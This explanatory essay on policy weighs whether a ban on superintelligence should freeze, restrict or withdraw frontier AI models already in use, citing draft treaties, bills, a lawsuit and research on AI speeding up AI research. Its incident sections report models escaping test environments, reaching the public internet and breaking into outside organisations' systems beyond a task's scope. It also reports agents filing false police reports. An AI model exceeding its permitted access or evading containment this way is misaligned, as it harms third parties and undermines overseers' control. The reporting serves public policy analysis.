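# Freezing or withdrawing existing frontier AI models under a ban on superintelligence

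## What a ban must decide about models already in use

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far better than people at nearly every kind of mental work. Legislators in the United States and Britain, and tens of thousands of people who signed a public statement in 2025, want to forbid anyone from building it. Such a ban would mostly cover systems that do not exist yet, but legislators must also decide whether general-purpose models already in use when it takes effect can keep running. Some of those models may be close to what the ban forbids.

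A ban on superintelligence can impose a freeze, under which existing frontier models keep answering questions and writing code, but nobody may make them or their successors more capable. Alternatively, it can order a withdrawal, which requires developers to stop serving the models. An intermediate option is revocable permission, under which a model may run only while it passes official review.

In December 2026 the leading public models are Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and Gemini 4 from Google. How close they are to a legal limit depends on how the limit is worded, but some people in the industry think they are already close. When OpenAI released Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that it could qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most mental tasks, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders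 floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so a ban that exempts "existing" models needs to specify whether the exemption covers models that only the developer's own staff can use.

### How developers make and serve a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. It begins as a very large set of random numbers. In the first training run, the developer's computers feed it text, have it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this trillions of times. The resulting numbers are called the weights. For legal purposes, the weights are more or less the model, because anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it.

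Regulatory proposals often measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty that would prohibit training any general system above 10^25 FLOP, above a trillion weights, or with abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's, unless the developer could guarantee its safety. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's leading models are far better. If a treaty with these limits were signed now, models in daily use would already exceed them. Limits set well above those models would leave much less to dispute about their status.

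After the first training run, a model is good at continuing a text but rather poor at following instructions. The developer then trains the same weights further, on examples of good answers and on tasks where a grading system scores each attempt. Much of a model's skill at long jobs, such as fixing a large piece of software, comes from this stage, called post-training, so a rule that caps only the first run can miss a good deal of progress.

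Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions, without changing its weights. A simple model that uses all N of its weights on every token needs roughly 2N FLOP per token, so the 100-billion-weight model above uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a thousand-token answer. It would have to write some fifty billion such answers before its inference used as much compute as its training. A limit on the size of training runs, however strict, does not restrict inference.

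Users mainly reach the model through an app such as ChatGPT or through another company's software, which sends requests to the model on the developer's servers through an interface called an API. That company usually adds scaffolding, meaning tools, memory and instructions around the model, and its customers may not know whose model they are using. In both cases the weights stay under the developer's control, so the developer can cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because it has published the weights and anyone may have copied them. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months.

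A freeze works on the training half of this process and a withdrawal on the serving half.

| Step | Under a freeze | Under a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| First training run for a stronger model | Stops | Stops only because the wider ban forbids it |
| Post-training that adds capability | Stops | Can continue in private unless the wider ban forbids it |
| Keeping the weights | Continues | Continues, unless the order requires destruction |
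| Inference for the public, by app or API | Continues | Stops |
| Inference by the developer's own staff | Continues | Stops only if the order covers internal use |

A company can stop training new models without withdrawing those already in use. After Florida asked a judge in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a company spokesperson said that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI did not need to switch off ChatGPT for the pause, which it says ended on October 1.

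The table's rows on private use are easy to overlook. A developer that withdraws a model from public use but keeps using it to write code and run experiments has complied with a narrow withdrawal order, but may still be moving toward the system the ban is meant to prevent.

### Three degrees of withdrawal

The mildest form is suspending access. The developer refuses requests from all users, or from some class of them, and leaves the weights where they are. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) covers a recent example, the federal suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026. Suspension is almost fully reversible technically, because the servers and software are still in place and the developer can start accepting requests again. But customers' software stops working in the meantime, and some customers will have rebuilt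 theirs around another model by the time the first one returns.

Developers already routinely retire old models, and a ban could require them to retire current ones too. The developer permanently closes the model to users, reassigns its chips, and stores the weights. Someone can still revive the model, but they would need to find hardware for it, and the longer it has been stored, the more likely the software around it is to need repair. These obstacles add only delay and expense. This is also the weakness of retirement as a safety measure, because a thief or the developer's later management could revive the model too.

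Destroying the weights is the only degree of withdrawal that a later government cannot undo. The developer could in principle train the model again from the same data and code, but the ban would probably forbid a training run of that size, and the result would differ from the original anyway because training involves many random choices.

Destruction is also the hardest degree to verify. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. An inspector can watch a company erase a copy but has no comparable way to show that no other copies exist. A developer that cheats therefore keeps a working model, while one that obeys the order loses its model permanently. With open-weight models, all three degrees have this problem from the start, because copies already downloaded still work after the developer takes down its download page.

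### Where bans stand in late 2026

None of the main initiatives has yet produced a binding ban, and they differ in which half of the process they aim at.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban only on developing superintelligence, to last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released it on October 22, 2025, and soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. A note under the statement distinguishes useful AI "tools" from superintelligence, which it describes as significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. By that definition, today's models are presumably tools, and the signatories have not asked for any action on them.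 In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, also proposes a ban only on development, which Britain would adopt on its own soil before recruiting other states.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that would forbid developing or deploying superintelligence.

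The British bill also covers both, although Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced it on September 8, 2026, had announced it in PoliticsHome as a bill to prohibit development in the UK and pursue a global agreement. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, drafted it. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* makes it an offence to intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligent system, and each day of continued use is a new offence. "Operate" presumably covers a model that a company runs only for itself, though the draft defines neither "deploy" nor "operate".

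ControlAI's draft has no exemption for models already in use, so the ban would apply to any that meet its definition of a superintelligent system. The draft defines this as a system that can seriously damage national security through its ability to neutralise, evade or disable the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not rely on a FLOP count or test score. A company whose existing model met the definition would have until the Act came into force, three months after royal assent, to stop running it.

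A model that falls short of the definition may keep running, but under restrictions close to a partial freeze. The draft lists four "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Work designed to materially improve any of them counts as facilitating superintelligence, which has a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Post-training that makes a public model better at finding security holes could plausibly qualify, even if the developer intended it for defence.

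ControlAI's enforcement clauses also contain rough equivalents of the three degrees of withdrawal. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice to a company that seems to be breaking the law, if the activity might contribute to superintelligence. An emergency direction goes further because it needs no breach. The Home Secretary could issue one if a precursor skill in some model is approaching a dangerous level and the direction is necessary. It lasts up to six months and the Home Secretary can renew it. A preservation notice would oblige a company to keep specified data and systems intact, which in practice could mean storing the weights. After a conviction, the court would have to order the relevant weights destroyed, along with training data, code, hardware and every backup, unless investigators needed some of it as evidence. Including the data and code makes sense, since a company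 that kept them could try to train a replacement.

The bill's offences apply only where a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens in the UK, so they might not cover a model on American servers that answers British users through an API. The bill is also unlikely to pass. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members rarely become law, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government has declined to support this one while it explores narrower measures.

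On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the five from developing or deploying AI models, but only new ones (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health or enjoyment of the community at large.

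Their evidence, however, comes largely from systems that already exist. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police, all by AI agents acting without human control. If existing systems do this, asking only for a stop to new ones seems odd. The plaintiffs appear to reason that the danger grows with capability. They write that today's frontier systems "are the least capable they will ever be", and that the risk will rise for as long as the companies keep improving systems they cannot control. This reasoning supports a freeze but leaves open what to do about the harm that a frozen model could still cause.

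Most of these initiatives leave readers to infer how existing models would be treated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has addressed the question more directly in a draft international agreement that would let those models keep running.

### What the choice turns on

A freeze is only worth having if the model's capability stays fixed. Can a regulator ensure this while millions of people use the model, when developers can improve the scaffolding, let the model compute for longer on each problem, or post-train it for what they describe as safety reasons? If capability does increase, would anyone outside the company notice in time?

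The doubts about withdrawal are more about users' losses and the government's legal authority. It is unclear how much businesses, hospitals and ordinary users would lose if access ended, and how much of that loss a published timetable or a switch to weaker models would avoid. It is also unclear whether a government can legally order a private company to take down a product that was lawful when it went on sale, and whether it would owe the company compensation.

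The decision could also affect whether the ban survives politically. Owners of permitted models can spend their earnings on lobbying to loosen the ban, while a withdrawal that angers millions of users might end the ban sooner. Which is the greater threat, and have earlier bans that spared or scrapped existing stock lasted long enough to tell?

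## The case for letting existing models keep running

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence would leave today's models running. The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt AI progress, for decades if necessary, but people could still use whatever version of ChatGPT existed when the agreement took effect.

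The agreement exempts old models even though MIRI's *Summary* of it says that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI with present methods is catastrophe. The same rule for old models appears in an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the exemption was not a late concession to industry. The earlier draft also has the same training limits, and its preamble commits governments to seek to preserve access to AI's benefits.

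### What the MIRI draft permits

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a model for that ability, or reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, so the draft limits the amount of computation used in training.

| FLOP used | First training run of a new model | Further training of any model, including one made before the agreement |
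|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Yes, without oversight | Yes, without oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Only with inspectors' approval | Only with inspectors' approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Only with inspectors' approval | No |
| Above 10^24 | No | No |

American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to give written approval. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

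The right-hand column makes the draft a freeze by counting any training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. Without that rule, a company could take a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, add almost 10^24 more, and call that a new run within the limit. Under the rule, it can add at most 10^23. Whether this would hold the model's capability roughly fixed depends on how much a developer can achieve with that much training, and on methods such as prompting, which the draft does not count as training.

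Running a model requires chips, so the draft regulates those too. Within 120 days, governments would have to bring every cluster larger than sixteen H100s into declared facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would check that the chips were doing either non-AI work or permitted AI work "like running old models".

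If inspectors had no reliable way to tell what the chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch them off. A permitted model could go offline even though nobody had found anything wrong with it. This is a real possibility, since the paper describes research on verification as still at an early stage.

The exemption matters because the limit on new training is so low. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. About thirty had passed 10^25, according to MIRI, starting with GPT-4. If the limit also applied to existing models, the agreement would outlaw most of the AI that people have heard of.

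MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* states the exemption most plainly, saying that people may keep using models "created before the agreement", including those above 10^24 FLOP. By that wording, a model's status depends on when it was created, not on whether its developer has released it. The exemption would therefore seem to cover the leading laboratories' unreleased models, which are the systems the public knows least about. A developer that saw the agreement coming would also have a strong reason to finish its largest training run first. However, the draft agreement's first article forbids deploying superintelligence, and that would apply to old models as well as new ones.

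### Why the authors would spare old models

People already benefit from existing frontier models. MIRI says the thresholds are meant to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. In 2025, it judged that frontier models were not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense". If that is right, withdrawing those models would deprive users of their benefits and do little to prevent superintelligence.

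New models trained within the limit would only partly replace the withdrawn ones. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and it imagined the agreement starting one or two years after publication. A new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then roughly match a 2025 model trained with three to nine times as much. DeepSeek-R1, which was near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Users who lost today's best models could therefore use new models about as capable as DeepSeek-R1, which would be useful but well behind what they have now.

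Another reason is that nobody can recall published weights. Scher and colleagues write that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using open models, but can stop them from making large changes through post-training, because that much training needs many chips for a long time. This is a good argument for leaving open models alone, but it gives only weak, indirect support for keeping closed models such as Claude or GPT running. If a government took down only the closed models, many of their users would presumably move to open ones, where no company can watch for misuse or suspend an account.

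The authors say they chose a "more permissive agreement" to balance benefits and drawbacks, and they concede that they may not have found the best balance. They also discuss a stricter option, in which governments would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others time to intervene. If the chips kept running, that country could move much faster. The authors accept the shorter warning because they think inspectors can track the chips and because they want to keep the benefits of using them. The shorter warning is perhaps the largest drawback of their freeze, since many of the chips that serve old models could also train a new one.

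Keeping the models also gives governments a reason to sign. Members could own AI chips and run existing models under supervision. Non-members could not buy the chips, and the paper suggests that the coalition could also stop them from renting chips or using models through an API. Withdrawing the models would remove much of this incentive, because members would no longer have access to the best AI.

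Scher and colleagues also cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. The treaty is a better precedent for the training limit than for the exemption, because it made navies scrap dozens of ships they already had, whereas the MIRI draft does not require scrapping any models.

### Two other plans that keep present AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, reaches a similar position with much higher limits. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that governments must prohibit some things, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, but manage powerful general systems, "which we already have".

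Aguirre would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 by outside estimates, so the models they produced would fit under the cap without an exemption. MIRI's draft needs an exemption because its limit is below the computation used to train models already in use. Aguirre would also cap how fast a system runs, at 10^20 FLOP per second, whereas MIRI's thresholds limit only training.

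Existing models would still be regulated under this plan. Developers would need licences to deploy the more capable systems, with requirements that rise with capability. Anyone who created or operated a highly capable, general and autonomous system would be strictly liable for the harm it caused, meaning that they would have to pay even if they had not been careless. They would be exempt if they could show that the system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee its safety. A chatbot that only answers questions might well qualify. An exemption would be harder to get for an agent that works unsupervised for a day on a company's software, as some agents now sold by leading developers do. A court could also order a developer to stop running a dangerous model.

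Aguirre would keep the rest because he thinks people would lose surprisingly little without AGI. In *Engineering the future*, another chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that "Tool AI", AI that stays under human control, would still be an enormous industry. Smaller models would still need a great many chips for training and inference, and companies would invest in making those models better and more specialised. Researchers have also barely begun to use what current systems can do. Aguirre admits that cures for some diseases would come later, which he calls a real loss, but points out that humanity can still build AGI later if someone finds a safe way, while nobody can reverse a disaster.

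The argument about waiting is stronger than the one about industry. Aguirre doesn't estimate how much revenue would survive the caps, and investors who paid for data centres expecting much better models might not be reassured by the word "enormous". On safety, the chapter says that tools comparable to "today's most cutting-edge systems" are probably manageable, but Aguirre wrote that in 2025, before the current models existed.

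ControlAI, the group behind the British bill, bases its argument on national power. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", the technologies and resources critical to building it, which expressly include AI systems now in circulation. They argue that a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because they believe that nobody could control it and that it would threaten the state that built it. But they oppose the United States giving up any precursor on its own, because armies, scientists and software companies depend on precursors and China would have no reason to follow. They want international agreements to regulate and monitor precursors instead, with terms that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

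This argument supports keeping the models, but it doesn't clearly support keeping them public. Elsewhere in the same essay, Leahy and Alfour complain that open access has let Chinese companies copy American models and let attackers use them against American targets. They compare this to giving away weapon systems. A government could meet all their concerns about national strength by restricting the strongest models to its own agencies and a list of approved companies, which most people would experience as a withdrawal. ControlAI's objection to acting alone also wouldn't apply if the ban were a treaty, because every member would give up its models together.

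### OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026

OpenAI briefly imposed something like a freeze on its own models. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in a training run was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and reached the public internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped those models from using tools during inference.

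OpenAI dated the pause from September 20 to October 1. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the wider halt began a few hours after the company disclosed other incidents on Friday, September 25, so most of the affected work stopped for about a week.

The public products appear to have kept running. The statement that IANS quotes does not list ChatGPT or the API among the things OpenAI paused, and Condon describes a halt to training and development. An interruption to ChatGPT would have been bigger news than a pause in training. OpenAI had been more explicit in the summer, after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It paused parts of its training for two weeks and said that work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training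 for two weeks* (2026). The September statement is less clear, because "our most capable models" could in principle include a model already on sale, in which case some customers may have lost tool use for a few days.

OpenAI kept serving its existing models through a week's pause in training, but a legal freeze would be harder. The company chose the terms, decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and knew that training would soon resume. A legal freeze would last for years and bind companies that disagreed with it. The US government showed no interest in imposing one. Condon quotes President Trump saying that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

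The pause was also stricter than the MIRI draft in one respect: OpenAI stopped some inference by its strongest models as well as their training, presumably because a model with tools can act on the world without any change to its weights. Its longer-term remedy was milder. In October the company said it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

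### Objections to the MIRI draft

Several critics have asked why the draft is so much stricter about new models than old ones. One asked for looser limits because training runs of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP had already taken place without causing a catastrophe. The critic calculated that sixteen H100s at half their top speed would need nearly 2,000 years to repeat such a run. A cluster of around 64 chips would still need about fifty years if algorithms became ten times as efficient, so governments could leave clusters of that size unmonitored. Respondents noted that the chips run about twice as fast at the lower numerical precision that suits AI training, and that tenfold was too small an allowance for better algorithms.

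MIRI's reasons for limiting computation at all give a fuller answer. Two models trained with the same number of FLOP can differ greatly in capability if one has better data and algorithms, and the developer finds out only after training. People have some idea of what an old model can do because it has been in use for a while, but they have no such record for a new model of the same size. This seems to me the best defence of treating them differently, though it does not apply to old models that a laboratory has not released.

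Others object that the draft's compute limits are lower than the thresholds in existing law. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models from 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26. A legislator who thinks those laws already go far enough will find a ban at 10^24 extreme. One of the draft's authors agreed that political feasibility had shaped the existing thresholds and said that MIRI had concentrated on safety. Exempting existing models reduces the problem somewhat, because voters whose chatbots still work have less reason to care where the limit is.

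Some safety researchers object to a freeze because they want to study models that are as capable as developers can safely control, and to use those models as research assistants. A freeze would leave them with old models, and the draft's restrictions on AI research could slow their work further. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may not be able to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and that building more capable ones to help would add to the danger. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but the coalition would have to approve each kind, and either the United States or China could veto it.

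Critics also doubt that the agreement would last. One reported that similar arrangements often broke down in war games. Another asked why a superpower would sign away a technology in which it led. The authors answered that countries would have a reason to join, because members could get chips and run existing models while outsiders would struggle to do either. They were less sure of the terms for leaving, and one of them admitted having little expertise on the subject. A departing country would have to give twelve months' notice, during which the coalition could try to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. That would be difficult if the country still had data centres full of working chips and had already decided to defy the agreement.

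The weakest point in the case today may be that it relies on an assessment from August 2025. Scher and colleagues judged then that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone. MIRI had already noted anecdotal evidence that AI was significantly accelerating work inside the laboratories, and the models now in use are far more capable than the ones it assessed. Scher and colleagues accept that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, their draft's limits on training would not be enough, and governments would have to control inference too.

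## The case for withdrawing them

MIRI's plan lets old models stay in use on the condition that none of them could cause a catastrophe simply by running, and that condition may no longer hold. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that can "substantially automate AI development itself", because it could help find algorithms efficient enough to make up for a shortage of chips. In either case, they expect that controlling inference would take more invasive measures than their draft contains.

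Withdrawing existing models is the bluntest way to control inference. Supporters can argue that today's models may already be dangerous, that they speed up the research a ban exists to stop, and that leaving them running makes it quicker to return to frontier development. Some also fear that companies would spend revenue from permitted models on lobbying against the ban.

### How many people want this

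Very few people want all current frontier models gone. Stop AI, a protest group in Oakland, California, appears to be the only campaign organisation that has called for this in writing. In a proposal that seems to date from early 2025, it asks governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model, defined as any model at least as capable as GPT-4. Governments would start immediately with all models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP.

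Stop AI would then lower the cap to 10^12 FLOP and gradually phase out every neural network above it. The gradual pace is meant to avoid "infrastructure collapse", although the group adds that collapse would be better than extinction and that faster is better. The figure of 10^12 may be a mistake. Stop AI compares it with the power of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, but Watson's power is measured in operations per second, while a training cap limits the total number of operations. One H100 chip performs 10^12 operations in about a thousandth of a second. Taken literally, the cap would outlaw practically every neural network in use, including those in spam filters.

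The group is small, and it may have narrowed its demand since. According to its Wikipedia entry, *Stop AI*, it dates from 2024, and some members have been arrested for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. By early 2026, Stop AI's description of itself on social media called for a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence and didn't mention existing models. A one-line description leaves a lot out, so the group's policy may not have changed. Either way, probably far fewer people hold the full position than signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

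The best-known call for a shutdown came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, in TIME in March 2023. He wanted governments to close the large GPU clusters (data centres full of AI chips) and stop all large training runs. That month, more than 1,100 people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The letter let companies keep developing and refining existing systems, as Fortune (2023) reported. Yudkowsky declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. His main concern was training, but closing the clusters would in practice have taken GPT-4 offline too, since a model with millions of users needs thousands of chips.

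Yudkowsky's later position does not seem to require withdrawing old models. According to The Decoder, he said in 2025 that he would call his book a success if it helped bring about "an effective international treaty shutting A.I. down". He seems to mean shutting down the development of AI, because the draft treaty on the book's website lets people keep using old models. In 2026 MIRI was still arguing for an "off switch", the technical and legal means to shut down unsafe AI systems as well as projects to build new ones. A government with an off switch could withdraw a model, but MIRI did not ask for every current model to be withdrawn.

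PauseAI does not call for withdrawal either. According to KQED, in 2024 it wanted to pause the development of systems more powerful than ChatGPT. Its proposed treaty would require an international agency to approve new deployments. Few people have argued for withdrawal at length, so most of the evidence for it comes from research on other questions.

### Whether current models are already dangerous

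In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the computer systems of real organisations without authorisation. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all from security tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live, and Claude carried on into other people's systems.

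Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts, found three of the four cases and announced them on July 30. That scan had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found the fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first filter had picked out, and found nothing else as serious. Severe cases therefore seem rare, although the search relied on the same family of models that had caused them. The January case is more worrying, because it went unnoticed for about seven months at a company that keeps records of its tests and has good reason to read them.

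The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A configuration error doesn't explain this, because the Institute had deliberately left the internet connected, as was then its normal practice. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames the incidents on its own operational security, but also on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

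These incidents show that a finished model can harm outsiders through inference alone, though the harm fell far short of catastrophe. In every case the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public models, so the incidents are poor evidence of what an ordinary customer could get Claude to do. They are more relevant to the risk of theft, because someone who stole the weights could also run the model without those safeguards.

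Withdrawal usually means suspending public access, which would have prevented none of these incidents because no member of the public was involved. An order would have to cover testing and other internal work to prevent them, but a government might hesitate to stop the tests that reveal such problems.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks from its models to be low, but a company's rating of its own product deserves some caution. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey whose sample size, questions and framing METR considered weak. In its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed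 that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low. METR's judgement carries more weight than Anthropic's own because METR is an outside group, had criticised the earlier report and had access to private data.

Withdrawal would also take the models away from people who use them for defence. A model that can break into a system can also help the system's owner find and repair its flaws. Attackers can use the same models to search for the same flaws, so the benefit depends on who finds them first. But the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* points out that open-weight models cannot have a kill switch. Attackers could therefore keep using those models after a withdrawal, and defenders who had relied on Claude or GPT would be limited to them too.

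### Whether they speed up AI research

Even a model that isn't dangerous in itself can undermine a ban by helping people build the next one. The best evidence on this comes from inside Anthropic.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

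The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

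The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, took the findings very seriously. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% in the most aggressive version of their model. They wrote the update quickly, warn that it may contain modelling errors, and couldn't settle why their model had been so far off. They based their figure on an interpretation of METR's work, so the two estimates aren't independent evidence.

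Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if overall progress has doubled in speed, researchers must be getting through work much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the public version. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute keeps growing at the old rate, the algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms had supplied two thirds of the growth, they would need to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

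In a simple model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to √(L × K), where L is researchers' labour and K is the compute available for experiments. If K stays the same, L must grow fourfold to double the rate and ninefold to triple it. Cotra then allows for new ideas getting harder to find and arrives at a factor of roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. The two figures are close, but their agreement is weak evidence because METR's earlier research found that people's answers to surveys of this sort are poorly calibrated, and Cotra describes the tenfold estimate as very uncertain.

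Anthropic is fairly close to this view. In the filing for its stock market listing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause of the increase. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one research skill in isolation: deciding which experiment to run and what to conclude from it. The researchers wrote eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data, and kept the details private so that models could not have learned the answers. The model under test designed the experiments, while a fixed second model wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt had up to forty hours on a single H100. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who had worked at organisations such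 as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They gave each task to at least two of these experts under the same conditions and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

The score is the computation the expert needed divided by the computation the model needed. If the expert took forty hours on the chip to reach a result and the model took twenty, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert attempt. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before then.

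Today's models reach a good result sooner, but the quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no recent acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers, which probably suit models better than much real research does.

Models look weaker when the task is to judge ideas before anyone has tested them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among humans was 77%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature as it stood in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models found similar broad directions but were far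 behind on concrete methods. A model can have good ideas without predicting what humans will publish, so both papers may understate what the models could contribute.

Even so, these results are some evidence that public models cannot yet replace researchers. They are much weaker evidence against the models speeding researchers up, because a person can choose the question and discard the bad ideas while the model does the rest. The speed-up is probably real, but estimates of its size rely heavily on one company and on evidence the public cannot see.

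### How faster research would weaken a freeze

METR measured a company with huge data centres and no legal limit on its experiments. Under a ban like the one MIRI proposes, large experiments would be illegal, and the danger would come from small, hidden projects. Nobody knows how much a frozen model would speed up the research that remained.

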